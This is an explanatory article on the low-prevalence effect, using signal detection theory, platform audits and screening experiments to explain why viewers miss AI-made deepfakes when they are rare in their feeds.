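# Why people miss synthetic media when fakes are rare in what they see

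## Rare targets and how misses are measured

The low-prevalence effect is people's tendency to miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it is rare. Someone who finds most of the weapons in a practice set where half the bags hold one tends to miss proportionally more of them when almost no bag does. Psychologists have studied the effect mainly in X-ray screening and laboratory search tasks, but it also bears on the newer question of why someone who can spot an AI-made video in a quiz might miss the same video in a feed. About half the clips in the quiz are fake and the viewer knows to look for them, whereas most clips on a given subject in a feed may be real and nobody has asked the viewer to look for anything.

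Synthetic media means images, video or audio that AI has made or substantially altered. *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, from the industry and civil-society coalition Partnership on AI, uses nearly the same definition and adds that the average person often could not identify such content as synthetic. A deepfake is synthetic media that a viewer could mistake for a genuine recording of a person, place or event. This is close to Recital 134 of the EU's AI Act, which covers material that resembles existing "persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic. Psychologists often use a narrower definition. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, Miller and Holmes, 2025), a review of 40 studies, counted only material that imitates an existing person's likeness or voice. A generated video of a flood in a real town is a deepfake under the EU wording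 but falls outside that review.

Prevalence is the share of the items a person sees that are targets, which here means fakes. One fake in every hundred clips is a prevalence of 1%. The figure depends on which clips one counts. Fakes could be rare in a whole feed but common among its clips about one storm.

Concern about rare targets began in medical imaging. Wolfe (2016) notes in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* that a radiologist screening women for breast cancer in North America can expect three or four cancers per 1,000 women. In 2005, vision scientists studied the problem with airport baggage in mind by having volunteers search cluttered images for tools. Since then, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, researchers have raised miss rates from 10% to 30–40% or more by changing only how common the targets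 are.

### Four outcomes

When someone judges whether a clip is real or fake, calling a fake "fake" is a hit, and calling it "real" is a miss. Calling a real clip "fake" is a false alarm, and calling it "real" is a correct rejection. The counts below come from *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes* (2023), an experiment in which people judged voice clips one at a time.

| | Listener answered "fake" | Listener answered "real" |
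|---|---|---|
| Clip was fake (2,522) | 1,841 hits | 681 misses |
| Clip was real (2,598) | 837 false alarms | 1,761 correct rejections |

The hit rate is the share of fakes that people call fake, which was 1,841 out of 2,522, or 73.0%. The miss rate is the remaining 27.0%. The false alarm rate is the share of real clips that people call fake, which was 837 out of 2,598, or 32.2%.

The hit rate is calculated only from fake clips, and the false-alarm rate only from real ones. So adding ten thousand real clips to the experiment would not by itself change the hit rate. If the hit rate falls when fakes become rare, viewers are behaving differently.

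Wolfe warns that "sensitivity" means the hit rate in medicine, while psychologists use the word for something else, which the next part defines. People who build machine-learning classifiers call the hit rate "recall".

### Sensitivity and the decision threshold

A high hit rate can come from skill at telling fakes from real clips or from a habit of calling everything fake. Signal detection theory, the standard tool for separating the two, assumes that every clip gives the viewer some impression of fakeness. Fakes give a stronger impression on average, but some real clips seem more fake than some fakes. The viewer sets a threshold and says "fake" whenever the impression exceeds it.

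Plot the impressions from real clips and from fakes as two bell curves of equal width. The distance between their peaks is the viewer's sensitivity, written d' and measured in standard deviations. The position of the threshold, measured from the midpoint between the peaks, is the criterion, written c. Researchers cannot observe the curves, but they can recover both numbers from the hit rate and the false alarm rate:

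d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] / 2

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that has a proportion p of the area to its left. Half the area lies left of the mean, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies left of the point one standard deviation above the mean, so z(84%) is about 1, and by symmetry z(16%) is about −1.

The formulas for d' and c follow from the two curves. If the midpoint between them is zero, the fakes' curve peaks at d'/2 and the real clips' curve at −d'/2. The hit rate is the share of the fakes' curve above the threshold c, so z(hit rate) = d'/2 − c. Similarly, z(false alarm rate) = −d'/2 − c. Subtracting z(false alarm rate) from z(hit rate) gives d', and adding them gives −2c.

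If a viewer catches 70% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of real clips, the z-scores of those rates are 0.52 and −1.28. Sensitivity (d') is then 0.52 + 1.28 = 1.80, and the criterion (c) is −(0.52 − 1.28)/2 = 0.38. A d' of 0 would mean the viewer cannot tell fake from real. A c of 0 would mean no leaning either way, and the positive value here means the viewer needs fairly strong evidence before saying "fake".

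If the same viewer becomes more cautious, so that c rises to 1.0 while d' stays at 1.80, the hit rate drops to 46% and the false alarm rate to 3%. The viewer can tell the clips apart as well as before but misses more than half the fakes.

### Why overall accuracy misleads

News reports tend to quote overall accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, but this measure is close to useless when fakes are rare. If 10 of 1,000 clips are fake, a viewer who always says "real" is 99% accurate but has a hit rate of zero. Josephs, Fosco and Oliva (2024) focused on hit rates for this reason in *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility to Deepfakes*.

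Precision answers a different question: when the viewer says "fake", how often is that right? It is the number of hits divided by all the "fake" calls, hits and false alarms together. Give the viewer with the 70% hit rate and the 10% false alarm rate those same 1,000 clips. The viewer correctly flags 7 of the 10 fakes and wrongly flags 99 of the 990 real clips. That makes 106 "fake" calls, of which about 7% are right. Written with prevalence p, hit rate H and false alarm rate F:

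precision = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

The table sets this case beside three others, with averages where whole clips do not come out.

| Per 1,000 clips | 500 fakes, c = 0.38 | 10 fakes, c = 0.38 | 10 fakes, c = 1.0 | 10 fakes, always "real" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 350 | 7 | 4.6 | 0 |
| Misses | 150 | 3 | 5.4 | 10 |
| False alarms | 50 | 99 | 28 | 0 |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
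| Precision | 88% | 7% | 14% | undefined |

The viewer behaves the same way in the first two columns. Precision falls from 88% to 7% only because real clips now outnumber fakes by 99 to 1, and it would fall just as far for a machine. The low-prevalence effect appears between the second and third columns, where the viewer's behaviour changes and the hit rate falls. Judged by accuracy alone, this change is an improvement, from 90% to 97%, and a viewer who wants to be right as often as possible should demand more evidence when fakes are rare. It makes things worse only if a miss does more harm than a false alarm, as it does with tumours and bombs.

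Rarity also makes d' harder to measure. If a viewer sees ten fakes among 1,000 clips, each fake moves the hit rate by ten percentage points. A viewer who catches all ten has a hit rate of 100%, and z(100%) is infinite. Researchers usually avoid this problem by adding 0.5 to each of the four counts, as Josephs and colleagues did, but the correction can mislead when fakes are far outnumbered by real clips. For a viewer who always says "real", it gives a hit rate of 0.5/11, or 4.5%, and a false alarm rate of 0.5/991, or 0.05%. The resulting d' is about 1.6, even though the viewer has not discriminated between any two clips. The number of fakes each person saw therefore matters when assessing a claim that sensitivity held steady at very low prevalence.

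### Tests with half real and half fake items

Most tests of human detection avoid these difficulties by making about half the items fake. Josephs and colleagues describe a 50% share as typical of deepfake studies and use it for their own baseline. *Human vs. AI* (2024) cites earlier tests in which people saw around 50 real and 50 generated images and averaged 49% to 61% accuracy. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 18 real and 18 AI-generated video clips and found 60% accuracy.

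When half the items are targets, a person who guesses or always gives the same answer scores 50% on average, so a higher score suggests some ability to tell targets from other items. This design also needs fewer trials. At a prevalence of 2%, an experimenter has to show 2,000 items to collect 40 answers about targets, and Wolfe points out that experimenters can't ask a busy radiologist to do that in an afternoon.

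Even in these balanced tests, the separate rates are more informative than accuracy. The 60% accuracy that Sarfraz and colleagues report averages over very different clips. Viewers recognised 79% of the videos that a model had animated from a still image, but only 43% of those it had made from a text prompt alone. Viewers called about 57% of the AI clips and 36% of the real ones "AI", which is fewer than half of all clips, and c is about +0.09, a slight lean towards "real". These averages don't support Sarfraz and colleagues' description of viewers as biased towards assuming that clips were synthetic. That bias does appear for real footage of natural scenery, where viewers were right only 48% of the time.

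A fourth set of rates comes from *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events* (2026), in which twenty reviewers labelled crisis videos as real, generated or uncertain. They chose "generated" in 60.3% of judgments of generated videos and 22.8% of judgments of real ones. The last column of the table below gives the precision for each test, assuming people's hit and false alarm rates stay the same when only 1% of clips are fake.

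| Test | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' | c | Precision at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face-swap videos (Josephs and colleagues) | 73.3% | 28.1% | 1.29 | −0.01 | 2.6% |
| Voice clips (*Warning*) | 73.0% | 32.2% | 1.07 | −0.08 | 2.2% |
| Crisis videos (*Can We Defend*) | 60.3% | 22.8% | 1.01 | 0.24 | 2.6% |
| Mixed AI video (Sarfraz and colleagues) | 57% | 36% | 0.53 | 0.09 | 1.6% |

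Josephs and colleagues calculated d' and c for each participant and then averaged them. The other d' and c values were calculated from the overall rates, which tends to give slightly lower sensitivities, so small differences between rows mean little. The false alarm rates matter more, and they run from 23% to 36%, well above the 10% in the 1,000-clip example. If people judged the same way in a feed with 1% fakes, about 97 or 98 of every 100 items they called fake would be real.

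Viewers who see mostly real clips might well judge differently. They could raise their thresholds for calling a clip fake, which would reduce both false alarms and hits. Precision, the share of "fake" calls that are right, also holds only for the mix of clips in a test. In one study that Somoray and colleagues reviewed, 81% of "fake" calls were right although viewers caught only 38% of the fakes, and that 81% would fall quickly in a set with fewer fakes. Some tests present a real and a fake version side by side and ask which is which. Listeners in the voice experiment did better in that format, picking out the fake 85.6% of the time. But because every pair contained a fake, the results can't be used to calculate a false alarm rate or to tell how readily people would have called a clip fake unprompted.

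A test in which half the items are fake can measure d' well but predict the hit rate in a feed badly. The hit rate depends on where viewers set their threshold, and an even mix of real and fake items gives them a reason to set it somewhere near the middle.

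## How often synthetic media appears in real feeds

The examples so far assumed a prevalence of 1% for convenience. Published figures for the share of synthetic media range from zero to 59%, mostly because they measure different things.

The broadest count includes all AI-made content, even cartoons and surreal clips that nobody would mistake for a recording. Deepfakes, which could pass as genuine, are just part of that total. AI-made misinformation only partly overlaps with deepfakes, since a generated cartoon can contain a false health claim and a realistic generated clip of an ordinary street may contain no claim.

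### AI-made content of every kind

The 59% comes from Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, which uses data from May 2026. "AI slop" is a common name for careless, low-quality AI content that people mass-produce to collect views. Kapwing opened a new TikTok account, scrolled through the first 500 videos and classed 294 as slop. In an earlier run with a new YouTube account, it classed 104 of the first 500 Shorts (21%) as slop.

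*TikTok Shows 3x More AI Slop Than YouTube, Report Finds* (Southern, 2026) notes that Kapwing, which makes video-editing software, has a commercial interest in the finding. The study's design is a bigger problem, because each figure rests on one account. TikTok shows new users broadly popular videos until it has data on their tastes, so regular users may see a very different mix. Kapwing also counted only obvious AI visuals and low-effort compilations with clearly AI-made scripts and voice-overs. A convincing fake would have been counted as human-made, so the 59% figure doesn't show how many deepfakes the account received.

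The share also varies by subject. Kapwing checked another 10,742 videos from the tag pages of 20 TikTok categories and found 57.4% slop in children's videos, 33.8% in health and 1.3% in fashion. The Star's *How AI-generated videos are distorting your child’s YouTube feed* (2026) describes a similar test by the New York Times, whose reporters played popular children's videos and then scrolled through the Shorts YouTube recommended. In one 15-minute session, more than 40% of the Shorts appeared to contain AI-made visuals, though that share is probably higher than usual.

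Searches give lower figures than new feeds. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) examined the top 30 results for hashtags such as #trump, #health and #history in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025. It found AI imagery in 344 of 1,410 TikTok results (24%) and 19 of 690 Instagram results (3%). More than 80% of the AI items were photorealistic, though not necessarily deceptive. Many of the political ones were satire that showed leaders as toddlers or in absurd situations.

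All of these figures come from new accounts or searches. The largest source on posts that real users scrolled past is *Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026), a study by the AI-detection company GPTZero, whose browser extension labels posts as people read their feeds. Between July and October 2026, the extension flagged 18% of posts as AI overall, and 42% on LinkedIn, 25% on Facebook, 13% on X and about 5% on Reddit and YouTube. Cui breaks the results down by length in characters, so the extension appears to judge the text of a post, and the YouTube figure is not an estimate of AI video. People who install an AI detector may also have unusual feeds.

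Production figures don't measure how often synthetic media appears in feeds. *Measured from the feed* (2026) estimates that about 6.2 billion videos are generated a year, based on its own measurements and counts published by AI video services. Some of those videos are private, and nobody knows how many people watched the rest. In CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*, the digital-forensics specialist Hany Farid estimates that half of widely viewed online content is fake, but that is an expert's guess.

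### Deepfakes that could pass as genuine

The most useful count of deepfakes comes from *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. In late August 2026, the researchers used fresh accounts to search each platform for 20 keywords, 15 about public risks, such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and 5 about AI itself, such as "deepfake" and "madewithai". The searches returned 10,722 posts, from which they randomly sampled 100 risk-keyword posts and 25 AI-keyword posts per platform, 500 in total. At least two coders judged each sampled post.

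The team found 43 deepfakes among the 400 risk-keyword posts (11%) and 32 among the 100 AI-keyword posts. Pooling the two groups would give 15%, but that figure depends on how many AI-keyword posts the team chose to include. The 11% is the relevant figure for someone who looks up a flood or a war. With 400 posts, sampling error alone gives it a range of roughly 8% to 14%. Of the 43 deepfakes in the risk-keyword posts, 29 had no AI label from the platform.

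The 11% is based on a broad definition of deepfakes. Following the European Commission's guidelines, the coders included realistic depictions of things that exist or plausibly could, and they judged posts as someone with low digital literacy would after watching once at normal speed. The share would have been lower if they had counted only imitations of real people, as many psychologists do. They still excluded 102 of the 177 posts in the full sample that AI or other tools had generated or manipulated. About a third of those 102 were illustrations or infographics, and most of the rest either showed things that couldn't exist or didn't look like genuine recordings.

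The coders also missed some. They called a post generated or manipulated only when they saw clear signs of it, and they set aside 14 posts as unclear. Five posts that they had marked as unclear or clean turned out to carry a platform's AI label. Rijsbosch and colleagues therefore describe their figures as a likely lower bound. The coders had, in effect, set a high decision threshold. The share q that they call fake depends on the true prevalence p, their hit rate H and their false alarm rate F:

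q = pH + (1 − p)F, so p = (q − F) / (H − F)

If the coders never mistook another kind of post for a deepfake (F = 0) and caught 70% of the deepfakes, an observed 11% would mean a true prevalence of about 15%. If they caught half, it would mean more than 20%. But with a 70% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate, the true figure would be about 9%, so the count is a lower bound only if false alarms were very rare. The strict coding rule makes that plausible for judgments of whether a post was synthetic at all. It is less certain for judgments of whether a synthetic post could pass as genuine, because the coders agreed only moderately on some criteria before discussing their differences.

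### AI-made misinformation

Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* comes from SIMODS, a project that tracks false and misleading content on six platforms. The team searched for posts from October 2025 in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain, using about 100 keywords per language on the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. A language model filtered out irrelevant posts, and the team then sampled 500 posts per platform in each country, weighted by views, so a video with a million views was 100 times as likely to be sampled as one with 10,000.

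Professional fact-checkers then classified each post. They judged 25.0% of the TikTok posts to be misinformation, and 24% of that misinformation contained AI-made images or video. Multiplying these shares suggests that about 6% of TikTok views on these topics went to AI-made misinformation. The table shows the same calculation for the other platforms.

| Platform | Misinformation | AI-made part of it | AI-made misinformation | Same, with a wider base |
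|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25.0% | 24% | 6.0% | 4.5% |
| YouTube | 12.3% | 19% | 2.3% | 1.9% |
| Facebook | 14.9% | 7% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| X | 10.6% | 4.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Instagram | 7.7% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| LinkedIn | 1.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The two shares can be multiplied because they come from the same sample and the second is a share of all misinformation posts, including text-only ones. The products are harder to interpret, because Science Feedback calculates the misinformation share against credible posts and opinion, leaving out abusive posts and "borderline" ones, which support a misleading narrative without an outright falsehood. The last column adds those posts back to the base, using the shares of problematic content in the same document.

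Either way, the products assume that the sample resembles what people see on these topics. Half of the keywords were ambiguous or typical of misinformation, such as "climate scam", which probably raises the figures. The fact-checkers' method lowers them. They judged AI use by eye and only in pictures and video, so they will have missed the best fakes and all AI-written text. They also checked for AI only in misinformation, so the table leaves out generated videos that made no false claim.

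That helps explain why the products are so much smaller than the 11% in the later audit. Across the four platforms that both projects covered, the simple average for AI-made misinformation is about 2%. The two samples were also taken ten months apart, and Rijsbosch and colleagues counted each post once, however many people had watched it.

AI-made content makes up a much larger share of fact-checkers' caseloads. The European Digital Media Observatory, or EDMO (2026), counted 252 items on AI-made content among 1,605 fact-checks in December 2025 (16%) and found 17% two months later. In Brazil, the fact-checking agency Lupa handled 39 AI fakes in 2024 and 159 in 2025, and their share of its checks rose from 4.6% to 25% (Agência Brasil, 2026). One of the five most widely circulated false stories in EDMO's *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026) concerned AI-made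 content about floods in Nepal and Tibet. But these percentages cover only the stories that fact-checkers chose to examine, which seldom include ordinary, accurate videos, so AI can be common among false stories and still rare among everything people watch.

### What viewers expect

Viewers don't have access to these figures when they decide how suspicious to be. Surveys suggest that most people think they see AI content often. In Verasight's *Eight-in-ten Americans see AI on social media at least sometimes* (2026), 36% of 1,000 US adults said they saw it often and 20% said always, while 16% said never or almost never. EMARKETER's *Consumers doubt AI content, raising brand trust stakes* cites a CNET survey in which 94% of US social media users thought they came across content that AI had made or changed.

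Those answers concern AI content of any kind, and Verasight asked how often people saw it, not what share of posts it made up. Someone who answers "always" may be thinking of videos of talking cats and still assume that a clip of a flooded street is real. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) is a closer parallel, though it concerns text. It asked Americans to estimate how many others used AI chatbots to write messages. Their average guess was 42%, which was too low, and they guessed even lower for their own friends and colleagues.

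Expectations can go wrong partly because people can only count the clips they think are fake. The formula above applies to viewers as well as coders. The viewer in the earlier example who called 106 of 1,000 clips fake, when only 10 were, would overestimate the prevalence about tenfold. The more cautious viewer, who catches 46% of fakes and wrongly flags 3% of real clips, would call about 8% of clips fake when the true share was 11%. Neither would learn of the error unless someone told them which clips were fake.

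Confidence makes this worse, because people who trust their ability to spot fakes will assume that noticing few means there are few. In Verasight's *Seven-in-ten Americans feel confident spotting AI-generated videos* (2025), 71% of adults reported at least some confidence in recognising AI videos. In the CNET survey, only 44% were confident about recognising AI photos and videos, though differences in wording may account for much of the gap.

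### Which fakes are rare

The measured share of synthetic media depends on the reference class, the set of posts used as the denominator. Experts who advised on the European indicators recommended comparing misinformation with other content on similar topics, not with all content. That makes sense for comparing platforms, but people's feeds mix all topics. *Synthetic Politics* (2025) estimates that AI had generated about 12% of the images in posts on X about the 2024 US election, and that 10% of the people who shared images accounted for 80% of the AI ones. Two users of the same platform could therefore have seen very different shares, depending on which accounts they followed.

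A rough calculation shows how much the percentage of fakes depends on which videos are counted. *SILC* (2026), a study of how apps deliver short videos, used viewing histories donated by 100 TikTok users, which averaged 332 videos a day. If a tenth of those, or 33 videos, concern wars, disasters and politics, and 11% of the 33 are deepfakes, the user sees about four deepfakes a day, or about 1% of all videos viewed. If 6% of the 33 are AI-made misinformation, the user sees about two, or 0.6% of the total. The one-in-ten share is an assumption, and the calculation omits deepfakes on other subjects, which neither project counted.

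AI-made content in general is not rare, at least on TikTok, and it is the majority in some children's categories. AI-made misinformation was rare even among posts on public affairs in October 2025, at 6% or less on every platform, although it may have grown since. Convincing deepfakes made up about one post in ten on risky subjects, well below the 20% in the main experiment on rare deepfakes, and they are probably much rarer across a whole feed. Viewers who have learned to spot slop therefore get plenty of daily practice, but mostly on clips that were unlikely to fool anyone.

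## Misses in baggage screening and mammography

Results with other rare targets suggest that viewers will miss a larger share of convincing deepfakes if these are rare in a feed. To show that rarity itself causes the extra misses, researchers have to use the same kind of target throughout and change only how many target-free images surround it, because the rare targets might otherwise just be harder to spot. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner did this in the 2005 baggage experiment, reported in Nature as *Rare items often missed in visual searches*.

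### Volunteers searching simulated bags

In one experiment, volunteers looked for tools among overlapping objects that resembled the contents of an X-rayed suitcase. Each image stayed on the screen until the volunteer answered, so nobody missed a tool for lack of time. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

WBUR (2011) reported an example that Wolfe gave in a talk, using similar laboratory results. A typical volunteer misses about four weapons when 20 X-rays of bags that hold guns or knives are mixed into a stack of 40, and eight or nine when the same 20 are mixed into a stack of 1,000.

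False alarms fell as misses rose. Wolfe adds that people miss fewer targets and raise more false alarms when targets become very common.

In 2007 Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff suggested a less worrying explanation, that volunteers who answer "nothing there" dozens of times in a row might press that key out of habit even when they have seen the target. When Fleck and Mitroff let people correct their last answer, the effect of rarity vanished. But other laboratories could not reproduce that result, according to Peltier and Becker's *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017), and Mitroff himself later reported a large effect of rarity.

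Peltier and Becker tested 141 students, who searched for a letter T among 24 very similar shapes. Each student saw 27 Ts in a condition where 50% of searches contained one and another 27 in a condition where 10% did. The hit rate minus the false alarm rate averaged 56% when Ts were common and 40% when they were rare. Students who did well in one condition tended to do well in the other (a correlation of 0.67). If the same holds for synthetic media, a quiz in which half the clips are fake could still give a fair idea of who would do better in a feed where fakes are rare.

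### Radiologists reading mammograms

Students have no training and nothing at stake, but Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested experts during their ordinary work in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. They chose 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 from women who showed no sign of it for at least two more years. They gave the images fictitious names and added them to an urban hospital's screening queue over nine months. Fourteen radiologists had agreed to take part, and none reported recognising a test case as out of place. The added cases raised the prevalence of cancer in the queue from about 0.3% to about 1%.

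Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a single session of about three hours. They knew it was a study, and half the cases had cancer.

Radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%) in the clinic and 12% in the session. All six readers in the session found seven of the 15 cancers that they or their colleagues had missed in the clinic, and each of the other eight was found by at least one reader. The signs of cancer were therefore visible in the images.

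The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the session, a difference that could be due to chance. Calculated from the overall miss and false alarm rates, sensitivity (d') was about 1.4 and the decision threshold (c) was 0.16 in the clinic, compared with 1.8 and −0.28 in the session. The radiologists demanded more evidence in the clinic, but they also seem to have been somewhat worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue. If only their thresholds had changed, false alarms should have fallen to about 10% as misses rose from 12% to 30%. The estimate is rough because there were only 50 healthy cases, but the higher threshold may not explain all of the extra misses.

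The main weakness of the design is that the two sets of readings differed in setting as well as prevalence, since one took place in a clinic and the other in a laboratory. Evans and colleagues explain that they could not avoid this, because radiologists would notice at once if half the cases in a real screening queue had cancer, and a laboratory session at 1% prevalence would take far too long. They argue that motivation can't explain the result, because radiologists should try harder when they believe a real patient's health is at stake.

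That argument covers effort but not the consequences of a wrong answer. In the session, a false alarm sent no woman back for more tests, so the radiologists had a reason unrelated to prevalence to flag doubtful cases. Evans and colleagues suggest that a better comparison would be to slip the same cases into follow-up examinations, where disease is much more common and the patients are still real.

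Wolfe suggests from these figures that rarity may account for about half of the breast cancers missed in screening, which are an estimated 20–30% of the total. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe also cautions that the researchers picked the cases for the study, so its 30% figure does not measure how well the hospital performs. The estimate of one half assumes that prevalence caused the whole gap between clinic and session, and that the chosen cancers, which were fairly subtle, resemble the ones that screening usually misses. The evidence is stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size. Wolfe reports a similar pattern among cytologists, who examine cells for signs of cervical cancer.

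### Newly trained airport screeners

Peltier and Becker cite a report that baggage screeners have missed as many as 95% of targets. That figure can't show the effect of rarity without a comparison to the same screeners searching for common targets. Wolfe and three colleagues made that comparison in 2013 with 125 newly trained US airport officers during their final evaluation.

Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a study in which baggage screening officers searched five sets of X-ray images for guns, knives and bombs. Half the bags in the fourth set held a threat, compared with at most 5% in the other sets. The officers found a larger share of the threats in the fourth set and kept some of that improvement in the fifth, when threats were scarce again.

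In the fourth set, but not the first three, the officers also learned whether their answers were right, so the gain reflects some mix of prevalence, feedback and practice. Still, the officers had just trained for the job and their results counted, and they behaved much as the volunteers had.

### Extremely rare items in a phone game

In all these experiments, researchers varied how common targets were as a group, but a particular kind of target can be far rarer than its group. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, give an example from mammography, where about 0.5% of women screened have cancer but fewer than 0.05% of cases show one specific sign of it, a distortion in the tissue's structure. No laboratory could collect enough answers at such low frequencies, so they used data from millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for forbidden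 items in X-rayed bags.

The game had 78 types of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found the types that appeared more than 1% of the time in 92% of cases, but found the 30 types that appeared less than 0.15% of the time in only 27% of cases. Across all types, detection fell in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered the detection rate by about the same number of percentage points. Frequency accounted for about 92% of the variation in detection between types.

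These differences are much larger than those in the laboratory, but they come from observational data. Mitroff and Biggs didn't assign items to frequencies at random, and some rare items may have been harder to see. Players had also seen the rare items less often and may not have known what they looked like. Airport screeners have the same difficulty with an unusual bomb, so the data fairly reflect the practical problem, but they don't cleanly measure how rarity affects someone who knows the target well.

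The same may be true of synthetic media, where slop is common and convincing deepfakes are rare. If people adjust to the frequency of each type, as the game's players seem to, spotting AI-made cartoons every day will do little to prepare them to catch a fabricated video of a riot.

### Radiology experiments that found little effect

Some experiments with radiologists found no such decline. In 2003 the radiology researcher David Gur and colleagues had 14 readers interpret chest X-rays in a laboratory at five prevalence levels, from 2% to 28%. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a reader gives a randomly chosen abnormal image a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen normal one. This area did not change significantly with prevalence.

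That measure, like d', reflects how well readers separate the two kinds of image and doesn't depend on where they set their thresholds. For the imaginary viewer who became more cautious, the area would stay at about 0.90 while the miss rate climbed from 30% to 54%. So there can be a large low-prevalence effect even when the area doesn't change. Evans and colleagues note that when Gur's group later reanalysed the 2003 data, the readers' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence in a way that suggests a shift in threshold.

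Gur's group also used a narrower range of prevalence, comparing 2% with 28%, while most experiments that found a large effect compared about 1% with 50%. The narrower range should reduce the effect but probably not eliminate it.

The contrast was weaker still in *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, by Reed, Ryan and colleagues. They divided 22 experienced radiologists into three groups and gave everyone the same 30 chest images, 15 of which showed abnormalities. Only the information the radiologists received in advance varied. In this experiment and a similar one by the same team, they were told that 9, 15 or 22 of the 30 images were abnormal. The team found no evidence that expectations about prevalence affected the radiologists' skill, according to its conclusion as quoted in Health Imaging's *Radiology*. But the lowest stated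 figure was 30%, about a hundred times the rate of cancer in breast screening, and the actual share was always 50%.

*An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* calculates from the two experiments that the radiologists spent an average of 8–10 seconds on each normal image when they expected few abnormal ones, and 17–18 seconds when they expected many. The team detected no effect of these expectations on accuracy. Perhaps eight seconds is enough for an expert to find most nodules on a chest X-ray, and the extra time was of little use.

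Another possible explanation is that radiologists who know they are in an experiment behave differently, because they expect the researchers to have included interesting cases and no patient suffers if they are wrong. Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, compared radiologists' readings of the same mammograms in the clinic and in a laboratory, and concluded that the laboratory readings may not represent clinical performance well. This weakens the 2003 result as a guide to clinics, and equally weakens the study by Evans and colleagues, which attributed a difference between a clinic and a laboratory to prevalence. Knowing about a test does not abolish the prevalence effect, however, because the volunteers and the airport officers all knew they were taking one.

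Most of the results fit the explanation that rarity mainly moves people's threshold for calling an image abnormal. This would explain why experiments that count misses find a large effect, while those that measure only the ability to tell normal from abnormal images find little effect. But the radiologists in the mammogram study also seem to have lost some of that ability, which a change in threshold does not explain.

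### Road hazards in brief clips

X-rays are still images, and the people who read them can take as long as they like. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, tested people on brief moving scenes instead. Licensed drivers aged 20 to 35, recruited online, watched clips from real dashboard cameras, each a third of a second long. They pressed one key if the clip contained a hazard and another if it did not. A hazard was anything that would require them to respond on the road, such as a pedestrian, an animal or a braking car. After each answer, the screen showed whether it was correct.

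Sixteen drivers did this in two sessions on different days. Hazards appeared in 220 of 440 clips (50%) in one session and 20 of 500 (4%) in the other. The drivers missed 18.2% of the hazards when they were common and 39.7% when they were rare. With rare hazards, their false alarm rate fell from 8.6% to 1.4% and their criterion rose from 0.24 to 0.99, but d' did not change significantly.

By changing their threshold in the session with rare hazards, the drivers cut their total mistakes by two-thirds but doubled the number of hazards they missed, the same trade the cautious viewer made in the 1,000-clip example. With their first threshold, they would have missed about four of the 20 hazards and raised about 41 false alarms. With the new one, they missed about eight and raised about seven.

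Kosovicheva and colleagues also checked whether drivers missed fewer hazards in the high-prevalence session because seeing more hazards gave them more practice. But drivers missed only 18.9% even in the first 40 clips of that session, which contained about 20 hazards. In another experiment, drivers could correct each answer before moving on, as in Fleck and Mitroff's design, and they still missed 34.1% of rare hazards, compared with 18.0% of common ones.

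In a further experiment with 32 new drivers, the miss rate rose from 36.6% at a hazard rate of 10% to 56.9% at 1%. Each driver saw only five hazards in the 1% session, so the 56.9% is less precise than it looks. The result still suggests that the effect keeps growing below 10%, the range that matters for a feed. Half of these drivers had read a warning that people often miss rare events, with an instruction to look out for the rare hazards, but it made no significant difference. With 16 people in each group, the experiment could have failed to detect a modest benefit, but a large one is unlikely.

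The rise in misses disappeared in an experiment where the drivers did not learn after each answer whether they were right.

Of all the screening experiments, the road-hazard study by Kosovicheva and colleagues comes closest to watching video online. It used ordinary footage filmed by other people, and the targets varied so much that nobody could search for one particular shape. The researchers list as limitations that the drivers were watching passively and had little at stake. These are serious objections for driving, but they also describe someone looking at a phone. Their other caveats do apply to feeds. The clips lasted a third of a second, much shorter than most clips people watch, and the results don't establish whether the effect persists in longer, continuous video. A good deepfake, unlike a road hazard, may also not be obvious even to someone who looks at it for a long time.

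### How browsing differs from screening

Like screeners, people who browse see a long series of items, nearly all of them harmless, and the occasional one that matters looks much like the rest. The table compares the conditions in the two settings.

| | Baggage and mammogram screening | Road-hazard experiment | Browsing a feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets are rare | Yes | Yes, in some sessions | Yes, for convincing deepfakes |
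| Instruction to search | Yes | Yes | No |
| Target | Known weapons or signs of disease | Anything a driver must respond to | Undefined, unless the viewer is suspicious |
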